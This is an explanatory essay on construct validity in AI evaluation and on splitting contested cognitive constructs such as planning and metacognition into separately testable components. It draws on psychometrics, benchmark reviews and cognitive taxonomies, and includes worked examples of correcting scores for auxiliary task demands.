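# Breaking contested cognitive constructs into measurable components for AI evaluation

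## What a cognitive construct is and why evaluators split it

A *construct* is a property that people infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. A cognitive construct is one that concerns thinking or knowing, such as planning ability, insight or self-knowledge. AI evaluators, who measure what AI systems can do, have to infer the planning ability of a language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text) from its answers. They can test a spam filter more directly, by giving it mail that people have already sorted and counting its mistakes. The term "construct" comes from psychology. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined it as an attribute that the tester supposes people have and assumes will show up in their test performance.

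To measure a construct, an evaluator has to choose a task, meaning a specific kind of problem and answer, and a rule for scoring the answers. Together, these choices are the *operationalisation* of the construct. A benchmark is a fixed operationalisation, with a set of problems and a scoring rule that different laboratories can run on different models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. Another team might operationalise the same construct through proofs, or through finding errors in someone else's working, and might rank the same models differently.

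Even a benchmark this simple measures more than one thing. The GSM8K paper attributes the difficulty of the problems to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, which could distort the result, so the researchers gave their model a calculator. Logical reasoning is a *component* here, a narrower capacity that an evaluator could test by itself. Arithmetic is an *auxiliary demand*, something the test requires but the evaluator does not want to measure. Whether reading comprehension is a component or an auxiliary demand depends on what one takes "mathematical reasoning" to include, which the benchmark cannot settle.

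Many constructs that evaluators argue about began as *folk categories*, which come from everyday talk about minds rather than from a scientific account of how minds work. An everyday origin doesn't disqualify a construct. Cronbach and Meehl recall that the idea of temperature began with some objects feeling hotter than others. Mercury turned out to expand as objects felt hotter, observers read the mercury column consistently, and the thermometer showed regularities such as melting points more sharply than touch did. Kinetic theory later explained why mercury expands with heat, and touch, originally the main criterion, became a marginal one. Whether insight or self-awareness will fare as well is still disputed.

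### Having a capacity and showing it on a test

A test score records performance, while the construct concerns competence, the capacity behind that performance. A model can score well without the capacity, or have it and fail for an unrelated reason. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists several such reasons, including a chance slip in generating the text, ambiguous wording in the question, and a scoring program that misreads the answer. On this view, a single failed item is not enough for a diagnosis. The paper accordingly defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over a "capability slice", a group of test items that share similar structured conditions.

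Requiring stable performance keeps evaluators from mistaking a chance slip for a lack of the capacity. It does less about the opposite error, where a model without the capacity passes consistently because the answers were in its training text or because some shortcut works on every item in the set.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin have an account of capability that covers both errors. It starts from an old idea about human abilities, that a woman can swim if she would swim were she to try. Applied to models, this means roughly that a model can do X if there is some way of setting up the test in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries to do X. The setup includes the wording of the prompt and the settings for generating text, so one clumsy prompt does not count against the model. Requiring reliability rules out luck. Requiring that the model try rules out accidental success, such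 as reciting a memorised answer. A model that does this was not attempting the problem, and its correct answer is no evidence that it could solve the next one.

The word "tries" is difficult because it is far from obvious that a language model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin do not assume that it does. They say a model tries to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, and they offer a behavioural check for this. Suppose a model has drawn up a delivery schedule. If it was really scheduling, a change that matters to the problem, such as an earlier deadline, should change the output, while an irrelevant one, such as new names for the drivers, should leave the schedule as it was. A memorised schedule fails the check because it does not change with the deadline. The evaluator sets aside the outputs that fail and measures how often the rest are correct. A wrong schedule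 counts as evidence of inability only if the model passed the check.

This check works well for scheduling or addition. Its proponents acknowledge two limits. It can't distinguish between processes that give the same outputs under every change, and for some capabilities it is hard to find a change that leaves the problem alone. Another hard case is a model whose training has removed every tendency to write hateful text. The model might succeed if it tried, but it never tries, and many people would hesitate to say that it still has the ability. Contested constructs raise a further problem, because the evaluator must know what the construct is in order to know which changes are relevant. It is hard even to say what it would mean for a model to *try* to have an insight, or to try to know its own situation.

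One can also drop the condition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability *P* that a model solves a given problem. If *P* is below a very small bound ε, success is practically impossible; if *P* is at or above a threshold δ, the model counts as having a stable capability rather than making lucky guesses. This is much easier to measure. But a memorised answer would put a model above δ, and a capable model that refuses to answer would fall below it. An evaluator who has to choose between the definitions would do well to record both how often the model made a real attempt and how often its attempts succeeded, since low scores from refusals and from failures call for different conclusions.

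### Construct validity

Even if the attempts are genuine and the scores stable, the scores may not support what the evaluator wants to say about the construct. The degree to which they do is called *construct validity*. Cronbach and Meehl introduced the idea to a wide readership because many psychological tests had no outcome to be checked against. A test that predicts who will pass a flying course can be checked against the course results, but a test of anxiety has no equivalent, since no single behaviour is anxiety.

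Cronbach and Meehl's answer was to check the test against a network of expectations about the construct. In their example, a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. That correlation could reflect proneness to anxiety, but it could also reflect academic ambition. X also correlates .45 with how tense fraternity brothers rate the student, .55 with how badly the student thinks under painful electric shocks, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible. Anxiety fits this pattern well, unlike ambition, so researchers can have some confidence in that interpretation, though Cronbach and Meehl insist that researchers only adopt a construct and never demonstrate it to be correct.

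Several narrower kinds of validity feed into the verdict, and a test of planning in AI systems can illustrate four of them.

- *Content validity* is the degree to which the items sample the whole of what the construct covers. If planning includes budgeting and revising a plan as well as finding routes, a test made up only of mazes lacks it.
- *Predictive validity* is the degree to which scores forecast a later outcome. A planning test has it if the models that score well in March are the ones that finish long software projects in June.
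- *Convergent validity* is agreement with other tests of the same construct. A block-stacking puzzle and a travel-scheduling exercise should put the models in about the same order if both measure planning.
- *Discriminant validity* is the absence of agreement with tests of something else. If planning scores rise and fall exactly with vocabulary scores, the planning test may be a vocabulary test.

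The last two come from Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. The matrix is a table of correlations for several traits, each measured by several methods. Researchers use it to distinguish agreement due to a shared trait from agreement due to a shared format. For example, two multiple-choice tests may correlate because both are multiple-choice. According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske wanted in part to supply a method that researchers could use in practice, which the 1955 network had not provided.

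Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree and show how to put rough bounds on it. They use the square of a correlation, which gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 36%. That share would then lie between 36% and 84%. They add that one validates an inference drawn from a test, not the test itself. For example, a planning score could be good evidence that a model will solve similar puzzles but poor evidence that it can run a project.

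Psychologists themselves have often skipped this work. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the 1955 recommendations, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. An AI evaluator who adopts a human test because of its reputation may have little evidence that it measures the intended construct, even in humans.

### What makes a construct contested, and three reasons to split it

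A construct is *contested* when people disagree about its definition, how to test for it, or whether it is a single thing. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others and one who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it does not. Neither is mistaken, but they hold different networks of expectations about aggressiveness, and until they share one, they have no public way to validate the test.

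One response is to split the construct into components, test each, and put off the question of the whole. Three considerations speak for it.

The simplest reason to split a construct is that a total score hides which part failed. Imagine a planning test with two equally weighted halves, drawing up a plan and revising it when something goes wrong. Model A scores 90 on the first half and 30 on the second, while Model B scores 60 on both, so both have a total of 60. If a job requires both steps, and success at one is independent of success at the other, A will complete about 27% of such jobs (0.9 × 0.3) and B about 36% (0.6 × 0.6). For a job that never calls for revision, A is a much better choice. A developer can also see from the separate scores that A needs work on revision.

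Splitting a construct also helps evaluators avoid treating different things as one because they share a name. Cronbach and Meehl mention a United States Navy aptitude test, the Relative Movement Test, which had one name and gave one score. A study of how people worked through it showed that it drew on both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning, so two recruits could fail it for unrelated reasons.

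The third reason to split a construct is that people may agree on the parts while disputing the whole. The two psychologists who cannot agree on aggressiveness could both accept a count of assaults as a measure of assault and a separate scale as a measure of repressed hostility. They would then disagree only about whether repressed hostility counts as aggressiveness, which is a smaller dispute because the data are no longer in question. Evaluators who cannot agree on whether a language model "really plans" can still agree that it tracks constraints but fails to detect when one of them changes.

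Splitting a construct has drawbacks. Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to divide a concept in two when a prediction fails, but they require fresh data to test the division, because the new parts may otherwise reflect only chance patterns in the first sample. An evaluator can always find some division on which a favourite model does well. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring components separately, but they also note that a benchmark combining several measures of one concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

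### From tasks to constructs

For most of its history, AI evaluation did without constructs. Evaluators tested a chess program by having it play chess. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, argued that this task-oriented approach breaks down for general-purpose systems and proposed construct-oriented evaluation instead. Users bring such systems tasks that nobody foresaw, so no list can cover them all, not even BIG-Bench with its more than 200 tasks. A task score also doesn't explain why a system failed. Testing driving may be enough for someone who only wants a car that drives safely. But to predict how well a system will find its way in a new place, recognise rotated shapes and draft engineering drawings, it is more helpful to measure the spatial reasoning that all three require.

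In their procedure, evaluators first identify the constructs from theory and expert judgement or from statistical patterns in existing scores. They then write test items that depend strongly on the chosen construct and little on anything else. Finally, they check that the results are stable when the test is repeated and that they predict what they should.

Wang and colleagues warn against simply giving models tests designed for people. Reversing the order of questions in a personality questionnaire has little effect on a person's answers but can substantially change a model's. Processing speed correlates with intelligence in humans, but smaller language models are typically faster without being considered more intelligent.

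The proposal rests on the explicit assumption that a fairly small number of constructs organises an AI system's outputs, as is said to be the case for human behaviour. Some of its promises go further than that assumption. Wang and colleagues imagine a system that excels in communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, and hold that one could confidently predict its performance as a medical assistant even in kinds of practice that do not exist yet. Such predictions would be valuable, but the claim needs evidence of predictive validity before anyone relies on it.

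*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) is a more recent example of *construct-oriented* work. It estimates each system's capability on eight dimensions separately, with a margin of uncertainty for each estimate. A report with one score per component is called a *profile*, and the set of tests behind it is called a *battery*. The paper also compares rules for combining the dimensions, ranging from one that lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another to ones closer to a weakest-link rule. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the lowest score becomes the overall score, so Model A above would get 30 and Model B 60.

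### What benchmark builders do in practice

Bean and colleagues tried to count how often the makers of language-model benchmarks consider these issues. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences (for three of the conferences, from 2020). A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened titles and abstracts and left 522. In a trial on 50 papers, this automatic screen found eight of the nine that a human had marked for inclusion. Next, 29 expert reviewers checked the 522 papers by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each of the 445, one reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the paper, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories.

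To check how much the coding depended on the reviewer, the team had two people independently code a random sample of 46 papers. The table shows the main findings and the level of agreement on the corresponding questions. Agreement is measured by kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than random answers would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding of Bean and colleagues | Share | Two reviewers agreed | Kappa |
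|---|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% of benchmarks | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| The construct is composite | 61.2% of benchmarks | 58.5% | 0.378 |
| The paper offers evidence of validity | 53.4% of benchmarks | 53.7% | 0.305 |

If the figures are taken at face value, splitting already seems to be common, but justification does not. Most benchmark makers describe their construct as having parts, and the reviewers recorded 261 benchmarks that measure the parts separately and 46 that do not. But just over half offer any evidence that the benchmark measures its stated construct, and only 35.2% compare their results with those of other benchmarks for similar constructs, which could provide evidence of convergent validity.

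The percentages are uncertain because the reviewers agreed only 68.1% of the time across all 30 questions, with a moderate mean kappa of 0.524. Easy questions, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available, raise that average. On the yes-or-no question of whether a paper explicitly defines its construct, two experts agreed only slightly more than half the time, about what coin flips would produce, so the 78.2% is the least reliable number in the table. The share of contested definitions also depends on which papers are counted. When papers without an explicit definition are included, the reviewers marked 225 constructs as contested and 203 as widely agreed, so the data support nothing more precise than "about half". The sample also excludes benchmarks that industry laboratories released without peer review, and the review cannot show whether those are better or worse.

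## Defining the construct and choosing its components

Before dividing a construct into components, an evaluator has to choose which version of it to measure, and that choice depends on how someone will use the result. The evaluator therefore starts with the decision the result will inform, then defines the construct, lists what the definition leaves out, and finally chooses the components. Metacognition, roughly thinking about one's own thinking, is a useful example because researchers have defined and divided it in several ways.

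Two organizations might both say they need a model with good metacognition but need it to do different things. An insurance company might want a language model to answer customers' questions and state its confidence in each answer. The company would send out the confident answers directly and have staff check the rest, so it has to decide whether this is safe enough. A laboratory that wants a model to teach itself a new field faces a different decision, because that model would have to notice what it has not yet learned and change how it studies.

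Evaluators can choose from several definitions of metacognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines it as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that also covers both beliefs about the nature of knowledge and the way members of a group regulate each other's thinking. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), experimental psychologists define the monitoring part much more narrowly, as the statistical correspondence between people's actual performance and their own reports of it.

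The narrow definition suits the insurance company, whose arrangement works only if confidence goes together with being right. Choosing it leaves out at least three things:

- knowledge of one's abilities in general, such as knowing before any question arrives that one is weak on tax law;
- control, such as trying another method after noticing a mistake, which the staff will do here;
- any claim that the model consciously feels uncertain.

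Putting the exclusions in writing helps prevent readers from later mistaking a good score for evidence about the untested parts. If the company decides next year that the model should redo its own doubtful answers, control will matter, and the old score won't cover it.

### Four levels of measurement

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which treats AI evaluation as a social science problem, adapts a framework from Adcock and Collier (2001) that distinguishes four levels. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term. The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition that connects the term to observable things. The *measurement instrument* consists of the procedures and materials for observing them, such as prompts, guidelines for human markers and scoring rules. The *measurements* are the values the instrument produces.

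For metacognition, the background concept includes all the definitions above and the everyday sense. The company has already narrowed it to a correspondence between confidence and performance, but this is still ambiguous. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes *calibration*, whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, from *sensitivity*, whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that a system can be good at one and poor at the other. The company needs sensitivity, because it has to decide which answers its staff should check. A model that gives 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for this decision. A model that gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one is badly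 calibrated, but the company could catch every error by sending the staff all answers below 97%.

The evaluator finishes the systematised concept by specifying the variables to record, which Wallach and colleagues call indicators, and a rule for combining them. Here the indicators for each answer are its stated confidence and whether it was right. One possible rule is to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first model above would score 0.5, the same as chance, and the second would score 1.

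Sensitivity depends partly on how good the system is at the task itself. Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well an observer tells two things apart. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, describes the two quantities involved. The first, d′, measures performance on the task, and the second, meta-d′, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, in the same units. The ratio meta-d′/d′ shows how good the monitoring is for a system at that level of performance. If Model A has a d′ of 2.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, its ratio is 0.7. If Model B has a d′ of 1.0 and a meta-d′ of 0.9, its ratio is 0.9. A researcher asking which model has the better metacognition would choose B, because it monitors itself better relative to what it can do. The company should still prefer A, because its confidence separates right and wrong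 answers better in absolute terms.

The company's instrument would consist of a set of real customer questions, an instruction to state a confidence level and a way of marking the answers, each of which involves a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence. An evaluator can instead use the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer, as *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) did. That study also had to replace meta-d′ with a measure from information theory, because meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives and so does not fit open-ended questions. Wallach and colleagues expect such practical limits to lead evaluators to revise the systematised concept.

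Measurements of metacognition depend on which questions the evaluator samples and whether the instrument works. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* warns that metacognition may come out high by accident if the questions are easy. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* first reported that, among four models, the more accurate ones used what they knew less efficiently, with a rank correlation of −1.00. The marking program was then found to have a bias related to answer length. After the correction, with the definition of metacognition unchanged, Mistral dropped from first to third in efficiency, and the correlation was −0.80 on one set of questions and 0.00 on another. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to turn −1.00 into −0.80, so the sample was too small to support a general claim even with a flawless marking program.

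Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotypes in language models, offer only general definitions of a stereotype, so the paid workers who helped make them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Keeping the levels separate also lets more people take part. The company's claims staff can say whether a confident wrong answer is the error that worries them most, even if they can't comment on log-probabilities.

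### Where components come from

The insurance company needs only one narrow component. An evaluator who wants to cover more of a construct such as metacognition, planning or insight needs a list of components, which can come from four common sources.

Human cognitive psychology is the most obvious. Burnell and colleagues use it to divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which regulate goal-directed behaviour. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They then divide each faculty further. Metacognition has three parts, with ten sub-abilities between them:

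- *Metacognitive knowledge* covers what a system knows about its own limitations, its learning processes, the contents of its memory and its behavioural tendencies.
- *Metacognitive monitoring* covers estimating the chance of being right, judging one's progress in learning, noticing errors and judging where a piece of information came from.
- *Metacognitive control* covers correcting errors and choosing a learning strategy.

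The company's component falls under the first item of monitoring, so even this list is coarser than the distinction between calibration and sensitivity.

Evaluators who start from human psychology can use divisions that, in many cases, decades of experiments support. They can also give people the same tests for comparison, as Burnell and colleagues plan to do. But the resulting list may include things that matter only for brains and omit things that only machines do. To adjust for this, Burnell and colleagues don't separate short-term from long-term memory, because that division concerns mechanisms specific to the brain. They add text perception, because language models take in text without seeing or hearing it. They also expect AI systems to develop capacities that don't fit anywhere in the scheme.

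Cognitive architectures, which are computer models that simulate how people solve problems, are a second source of components. One of the best known is ACT-R. Kyllonen explains in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* that ACT-R distinguishes memory for facts from memory for procedures and has separate modules for goals, perception and movement. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (AAAI 2026), Cui, Jiang and colleagues start from ACT-R and arrive at five capabilities with 16 operations. They break the task of planning a week in Kyoto on $1,500 into steps that use factual recall, goal decomposition, mathematical computation and other operations. An architecture is helpful because it describes how the parts work together on one task, so an evaluator can look for the step that failed. It is less helpful for abilities its designers did not set out to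 simulate; the 16 operations, for instance, include none for understanding other people.

Cui and colleagues describe their components as orthogonal, or independent of each other, as they take the modules of ACT-R to be, but their evidence does not establish this. Four experts judged whether each test item called on only the intended operation. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.79), but their agreement does not show that scores on different operations vary independently. The metacognition tests in particular depend on the other operations, because the model answers items from those operations, rates its confidence, judges its reasoning and may revise its answer. On English rule-execution items, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on fell from 40% correct to 13% after reflection, while GPT-4.1 rose from about 17% to 25%. This may reflect a difference in metacognition, but Qwen3-32B also started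 with more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones. Cui and colleagues also use "calibration" for the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A model that overstates its confidence by the same amount every time could have a perfect correlation, so this measure is closer to sensitivity. Comparing "calibration" scores across studies therefore requires checking which of the two each study measured.

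A third option is to collect the labels that existing benchmarks already use. Every component then already has a test, but the list omits whatever benchmark makers have neglected. Fang and colleagues derived 14 domains and 91 subskills from psychology textbooks and literature searches, then used language models to apply these labels to 15,934 papers on language models from four conferences between 2023 and 2025. Only 482 papers, or 3.0%, studied metacognition directly. Of these, 98.3% dealt with monitoring, 57.1% with regulation and 17.0% with metacognitive knowledge. These figures depend on automatic labelling and include many papers that introduce no benchmark. Still, someone who built a list from current practice would be sure to include monitoring but could easily miss metacognitive knowledge, such as whether a model knows its own limits. Cui and colleagues could reuse existing data for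 six of their 16 operations and adapt it for four more, but had to create data for the remaining six, including all four metacognitive ones.

The fourth source is comparative psychology, the study of minds across species. In *Towards a bottom-up perspective on animal and human cognition* (2010), de Waal and Ferrari complained that their field had spent decades on all-or-nothing questions, such as which animals can plan for the future or have a theory of mind (an understanding of what others believe and want). These questions set species against each other and did little to explain how any animal does these things. De Waal and Ferrari proposed starting with the simpler capacities that underlie the larger ones and that many species may share. For theory of mind, researchers could first test whether an animal follows another's gaze, and then whether it takes account of what the other can see.

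This approach favours capacities that a subject can have in part and tests that need no language. Monkeys can't report their confidence, so in some metacognition experiments researchers let them skip trials and observe whether they skip the ones they tend to get wrong. An evaluator could offer a language model the same choice, so that the result doesn't depend on how the model words its confidence. The approach is less useful for abilities that exist only in language, such as describing one's own limits. Its rationale is also weaker for AI. De Waal and Ferrari appeal to neuroscience and evolutionary biology, but a language model shares no ancestors with primates, and its complex abilities need not depend on the same simple ones. Fang and colleagues, for example, cite models that did well on difficult reasoning tests but failed at counting. Not all comparative psychologists have adopted the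 approach either. According to *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, the dominant approach in the field still assumes general capacities, such as insight and problem solving, that differ between species only in degree.

For most constructs, human psychology is probably the best place to start, since it offers the most candidate components and the most evidence about them. The other sources can then help find components it missed. Candidates from any source are still hypotheses about an AI system, and evidence that two abilities are separate in people doesn't show that they are separate in a model.

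### One ability under several headings

Different taxonomies often contain the same ability but file it in different places. The table compares three of them.

| Ability | Burnell and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Executive functions | No separate entry; goal decomposition comes under goal setting | Planning and decision-making, a domain of its own |
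| Working memory | Executive functions | Metacognitive monitoring | Memory |
| Calculation | Reasoning | Procedural rule execution | No separate entry |
| Creativity | Not a faculty | No separate entry | Creativity and innovation, a domain of its own |

Burnell and colleagues define working memory as the ability to manipulate information internally in service of a goal. Despite its name, they regard it as a combination of memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Fang and colleagues emphasise holding information for a short time, which makes it a kind of memory. Both choices are defensible, but they affect the scores for whole categories. A model that is weak in working memory and average in everything else would get a low score for executive functions under one scheme, for metacognition under another and for memory under a third. Two laboratories could then agree about every answer the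 model gave but disagree about whether it has poor metacognition. They can avoid this by comparing scores for the lowest-level components and checking how each is defined.

Creativity is a harder case because people disagree about whether to list it at all. Burnell and colleagues note that a common definition requires output to be both novel and of high quality. Judgements of quality are subjective and differ between fields, especially when the output has features nobody has seen before. One could also argue that novelty and quality are features of intelligent behaviour in general, rather than of a separate creative ability. They therefore assess processes that contribute to creativity and already appear elsewhere in the taxonomy: cognitive flexibility (switching between ways of thinking and producing varied ideas), world knowledge and problem solving.

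This gives evaluators something they can score with less argument, but it does not measure creativity. A model could do well on all three processes and never produce anything people would call original. Kyllonen reports a related criticism of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a widely used taxonomy of human abilities. It puts producing ideas and retrieving knowledge into a single factor, although many consider producing ideas the essence of creativity and retrieving knowledge not creative at all. Listing creativity as a domain does not solve the problem either. Fang and colleagues give it seven subskills, including curiosity and intrinsic motivation, which are hard to observe in a model's output, and all 75 papers they found on creativity studied how ideas are generated. If a decision depends on creativity, such as whether to use a model for advertising ideas, it seems better to define the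 term for that purpose and have specialists judge the results than to infer creativity from flexibility and knowledge.

### What makes a good split, and when to stop

Kyllonen wants a taxonomy of abilities to be comprehensive but parsimonious, with little overlap and easy-to-understand definitions. An evaluator splitting a single construct can use similar criteria.

The first is coverage, which means the components together should account for everything in the chosen definition. They do not have to cover everything in the background concept, so the insurance company can ignore control.

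Components should also overlap as little as possible. Two components overlap when the same test item could measure either. Noticing an error and correcting it are hard to separate, because a model that fails to notice an error will usually fail to correct it too. The evaluator can reduce the overlap by pointing out the error and asking only for the correction. Fang and colleagues let their domains overlap by including the evaluation of possible solutions in both metacognition and planning. This does little harm when labeling papers, but in a test battery one weakness would lower two scores.

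Each component should have its own way of failing. Burnell and colleagues use this criterion to separate learning from memory, which are closely linked. A system fails at learning if it recalls what it already knew but cannot take in a new fact, and it fails at memory if it takes in the fact but later loses it. If an evaluator can't describe an error that would count against only one of two components, there is little reason to separate them.

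Finally, it should be possible to have one component without the other. An evaluator designing a battery may have only a plausible case, such as the model above that was sensitive but badly calibrated, but real cases are better evidence. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 524 items to 20 language models and found a correlation of only .17 between judging their answers afterwards and regulating their approach beforehand. But with 20 models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −.3 to almost .6, so a fairly strong link remains possible. Cacioli relies mainly on individual models that showed one ability without the other.

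Almost any component can be split further, so an evaluator also needs reasons to stop. The simplest is that another split would not affect the decision. The insurance company does not need separate scores for noticing arithmetic errors and noticing factual errors if staff will check both in the same way.

Another reason is that the scores may not be precise enough to tell the parts apart. Kyllonen describes critics of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model who think it contains too many abilities, and that separate scores for them are often unjustified because one general factor explains so much of the variation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that does not come from measurement error. If two tests have the same reliability *r* and the same spread of scores, and correlate *c* with each other, a standard formula gives the reliability of the difference between their scores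 as (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). School subjects in PISA, an international test of students, correlate between .8 and .9. If two tests each had a reliability of .90 and correlated .80, the reliability of the difference would be .50, so half the variation in that difference would be error.

The number of test items also limits how many components an evaluation can score separately. With 500 items and two components, each component gets 250, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the same 500 items are divided among the ten metacognitive sub-abilities of Burnell and colleagues, each gets 50, and the margin grows to about 14 points. A model that scored 45% on one sub-ability and 60% on another might then be equally good at both. In that case, the evaluator can keep both in the definition, sample items from each, and report one score for the pair.

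## Writing tests that isolate one component

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring components separately, but hardly any test item requires only one component. For example, Burnell and colleagues list noticing errors under metacognitive monitoring. To test this, an evaluator might show a language model an eight-line solution to a maths problem, with a mistake in one line, and ask only for that line's number. To succeed, the model has to read the solution, know the mathematics, notice the mistake, keep track of the line numbers and leave out any explanation that would confuse the scoring program. Every requirement except noticing the mistake is an auxiliary demand. The evaluator should list these demands before writing any items, because each could cause a wrong answer.

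The next step is to write a control item that removes the target demand and keeps everything else the same. Here the evaluator could keep the solution and answer format but ask which line converts hours into minutes. If a model can't answer that, it has trouble with the reading or the format, and its failure on the test item is not evidence that it overlooks mistakes. The control also has to match the test item in length and layout, because a two-line solution would be easier for reasons unrelated to noticing mistakes.

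Controls can also expose flaws in the test items. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether models understand emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer, and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. But a model might prefer the first sentence only because writers stress some kinds of words more often. To check this, Pasternak ran every item again without the question. Models should then score at chance unless the items contain a clue to the answer. The larger models scored slightly above chance, so the items did contain one. Scores with the question were much higher, so the clue could account for only a small part of them.

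### Correcting a score for auxiliary demands

Suppose the model scores 0.48 on the error-noticing task. The evaluator adds two controls. In the format-only control, the evaluator tells the model which line is wrong and asks it to report that line in the required format, and the model scores 0.80. In the comprehension-only control, the evaluator asks what particular lines do and accepts any clear answer, and the model scores 0.75. If success requires format, comprehension and noticing, and the three are independent, the full score is the product of all three. Dividing by the two known scores gives the third:

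0.48 / (0.80 × 0.75) = 0.80

The model would then notice four mistakes in five, although its raw score was below one half.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) uses the same product rule for simulated agents that have to see a reward and steer towards it. Good steering is no use to an agent that can't see the reward, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Where one ability can stand in for another, the paper adds them instead, and the division above would be wrong.

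Independence means that failing one demand makes failing another neither more nor less likely. This is often untrue, because a long or badly worded solution can make the model fail all the demands at once. When failures cluster, the estimate is too high. In the extreme case, the model understands the solution only on items where it also gets the format right. It then meets both auxiliary demands on 0.75 of the items instead of 0.60, and it notices the mistake on 0.48 / 0.75 = 0.64 of those. The estimate is also too high if the comprehension control uses the strict answer format, because the 0.75 then already includes the format failures and the division counts them twice.

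The estimate is too low when the demands compete. A model might follow the format 80% of the time when it already knows the answer, but only 70% of the time when it also has to search for a mistake. The correct estimate would then be 0.48 / (0.70 × 0.75), or about 0.91. Even if the auxiliary abilities stay at their control levels, an evaluator who doesn't know how the failures overlap can only conclude that the model notices between 48% and 93% of the mistakes.

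The hours-and-minutes control avoids part of the problem because it tests reading and format together. If the model scores 0.70 on it, the estimate is 0.48 / 0.70, or about 0.69, with no assumption about how reading and format are related. Separate controls are still useful for identifying which demand lowers the score.

If all three tests are multiple-choice with four options, a model that can't do the task still gets about a quarter of the answers right by guessing. Removing the expected lucky guesses from each score before dividing lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.63. The estimate also combines the sampling error of all three scores. With 100 items in each test, the margin of error around 0.80 is about 0.20.

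### Varying difficulty along one dimension

A test at a single level of difficulty may be so easy that every model passes or so hard that every model fails. The evaluator can instead make the target demand harder in steps and keep the task's other demands constant. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use arithmetic to explain the difference between target and other demands. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas turning the sum into a word problem changes the other demands.

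*A Cognitive Battery for Foundation Models*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies this idea to a whole battery. It has five evaluations:

| Evaluation | Component |
|---|---|
| Controlled Distractor Injection | Selective attention |
| Alien Grammar Induction | Fluid learning |
| Epistemic Calibration Under Uncertainty | Metacognitive calibration |
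| Dynamic Rule Override | Executive control |
| Recursive Belief Tracking | Theory of mind |

A program generates the 25,390 items from a set of rules, in 1,138 types of sub-task. Each evaluation varies difficulty along its own axis, such as the number of distractors, the number of rules or the order of recursion. In belief tracking, for example, a question about what Anna thinks is first-order, and a question about what Ben thinks Anna thinks is second-order. Plotting accuracy against difficulty gives a curve that the paper calls a degradation profile.

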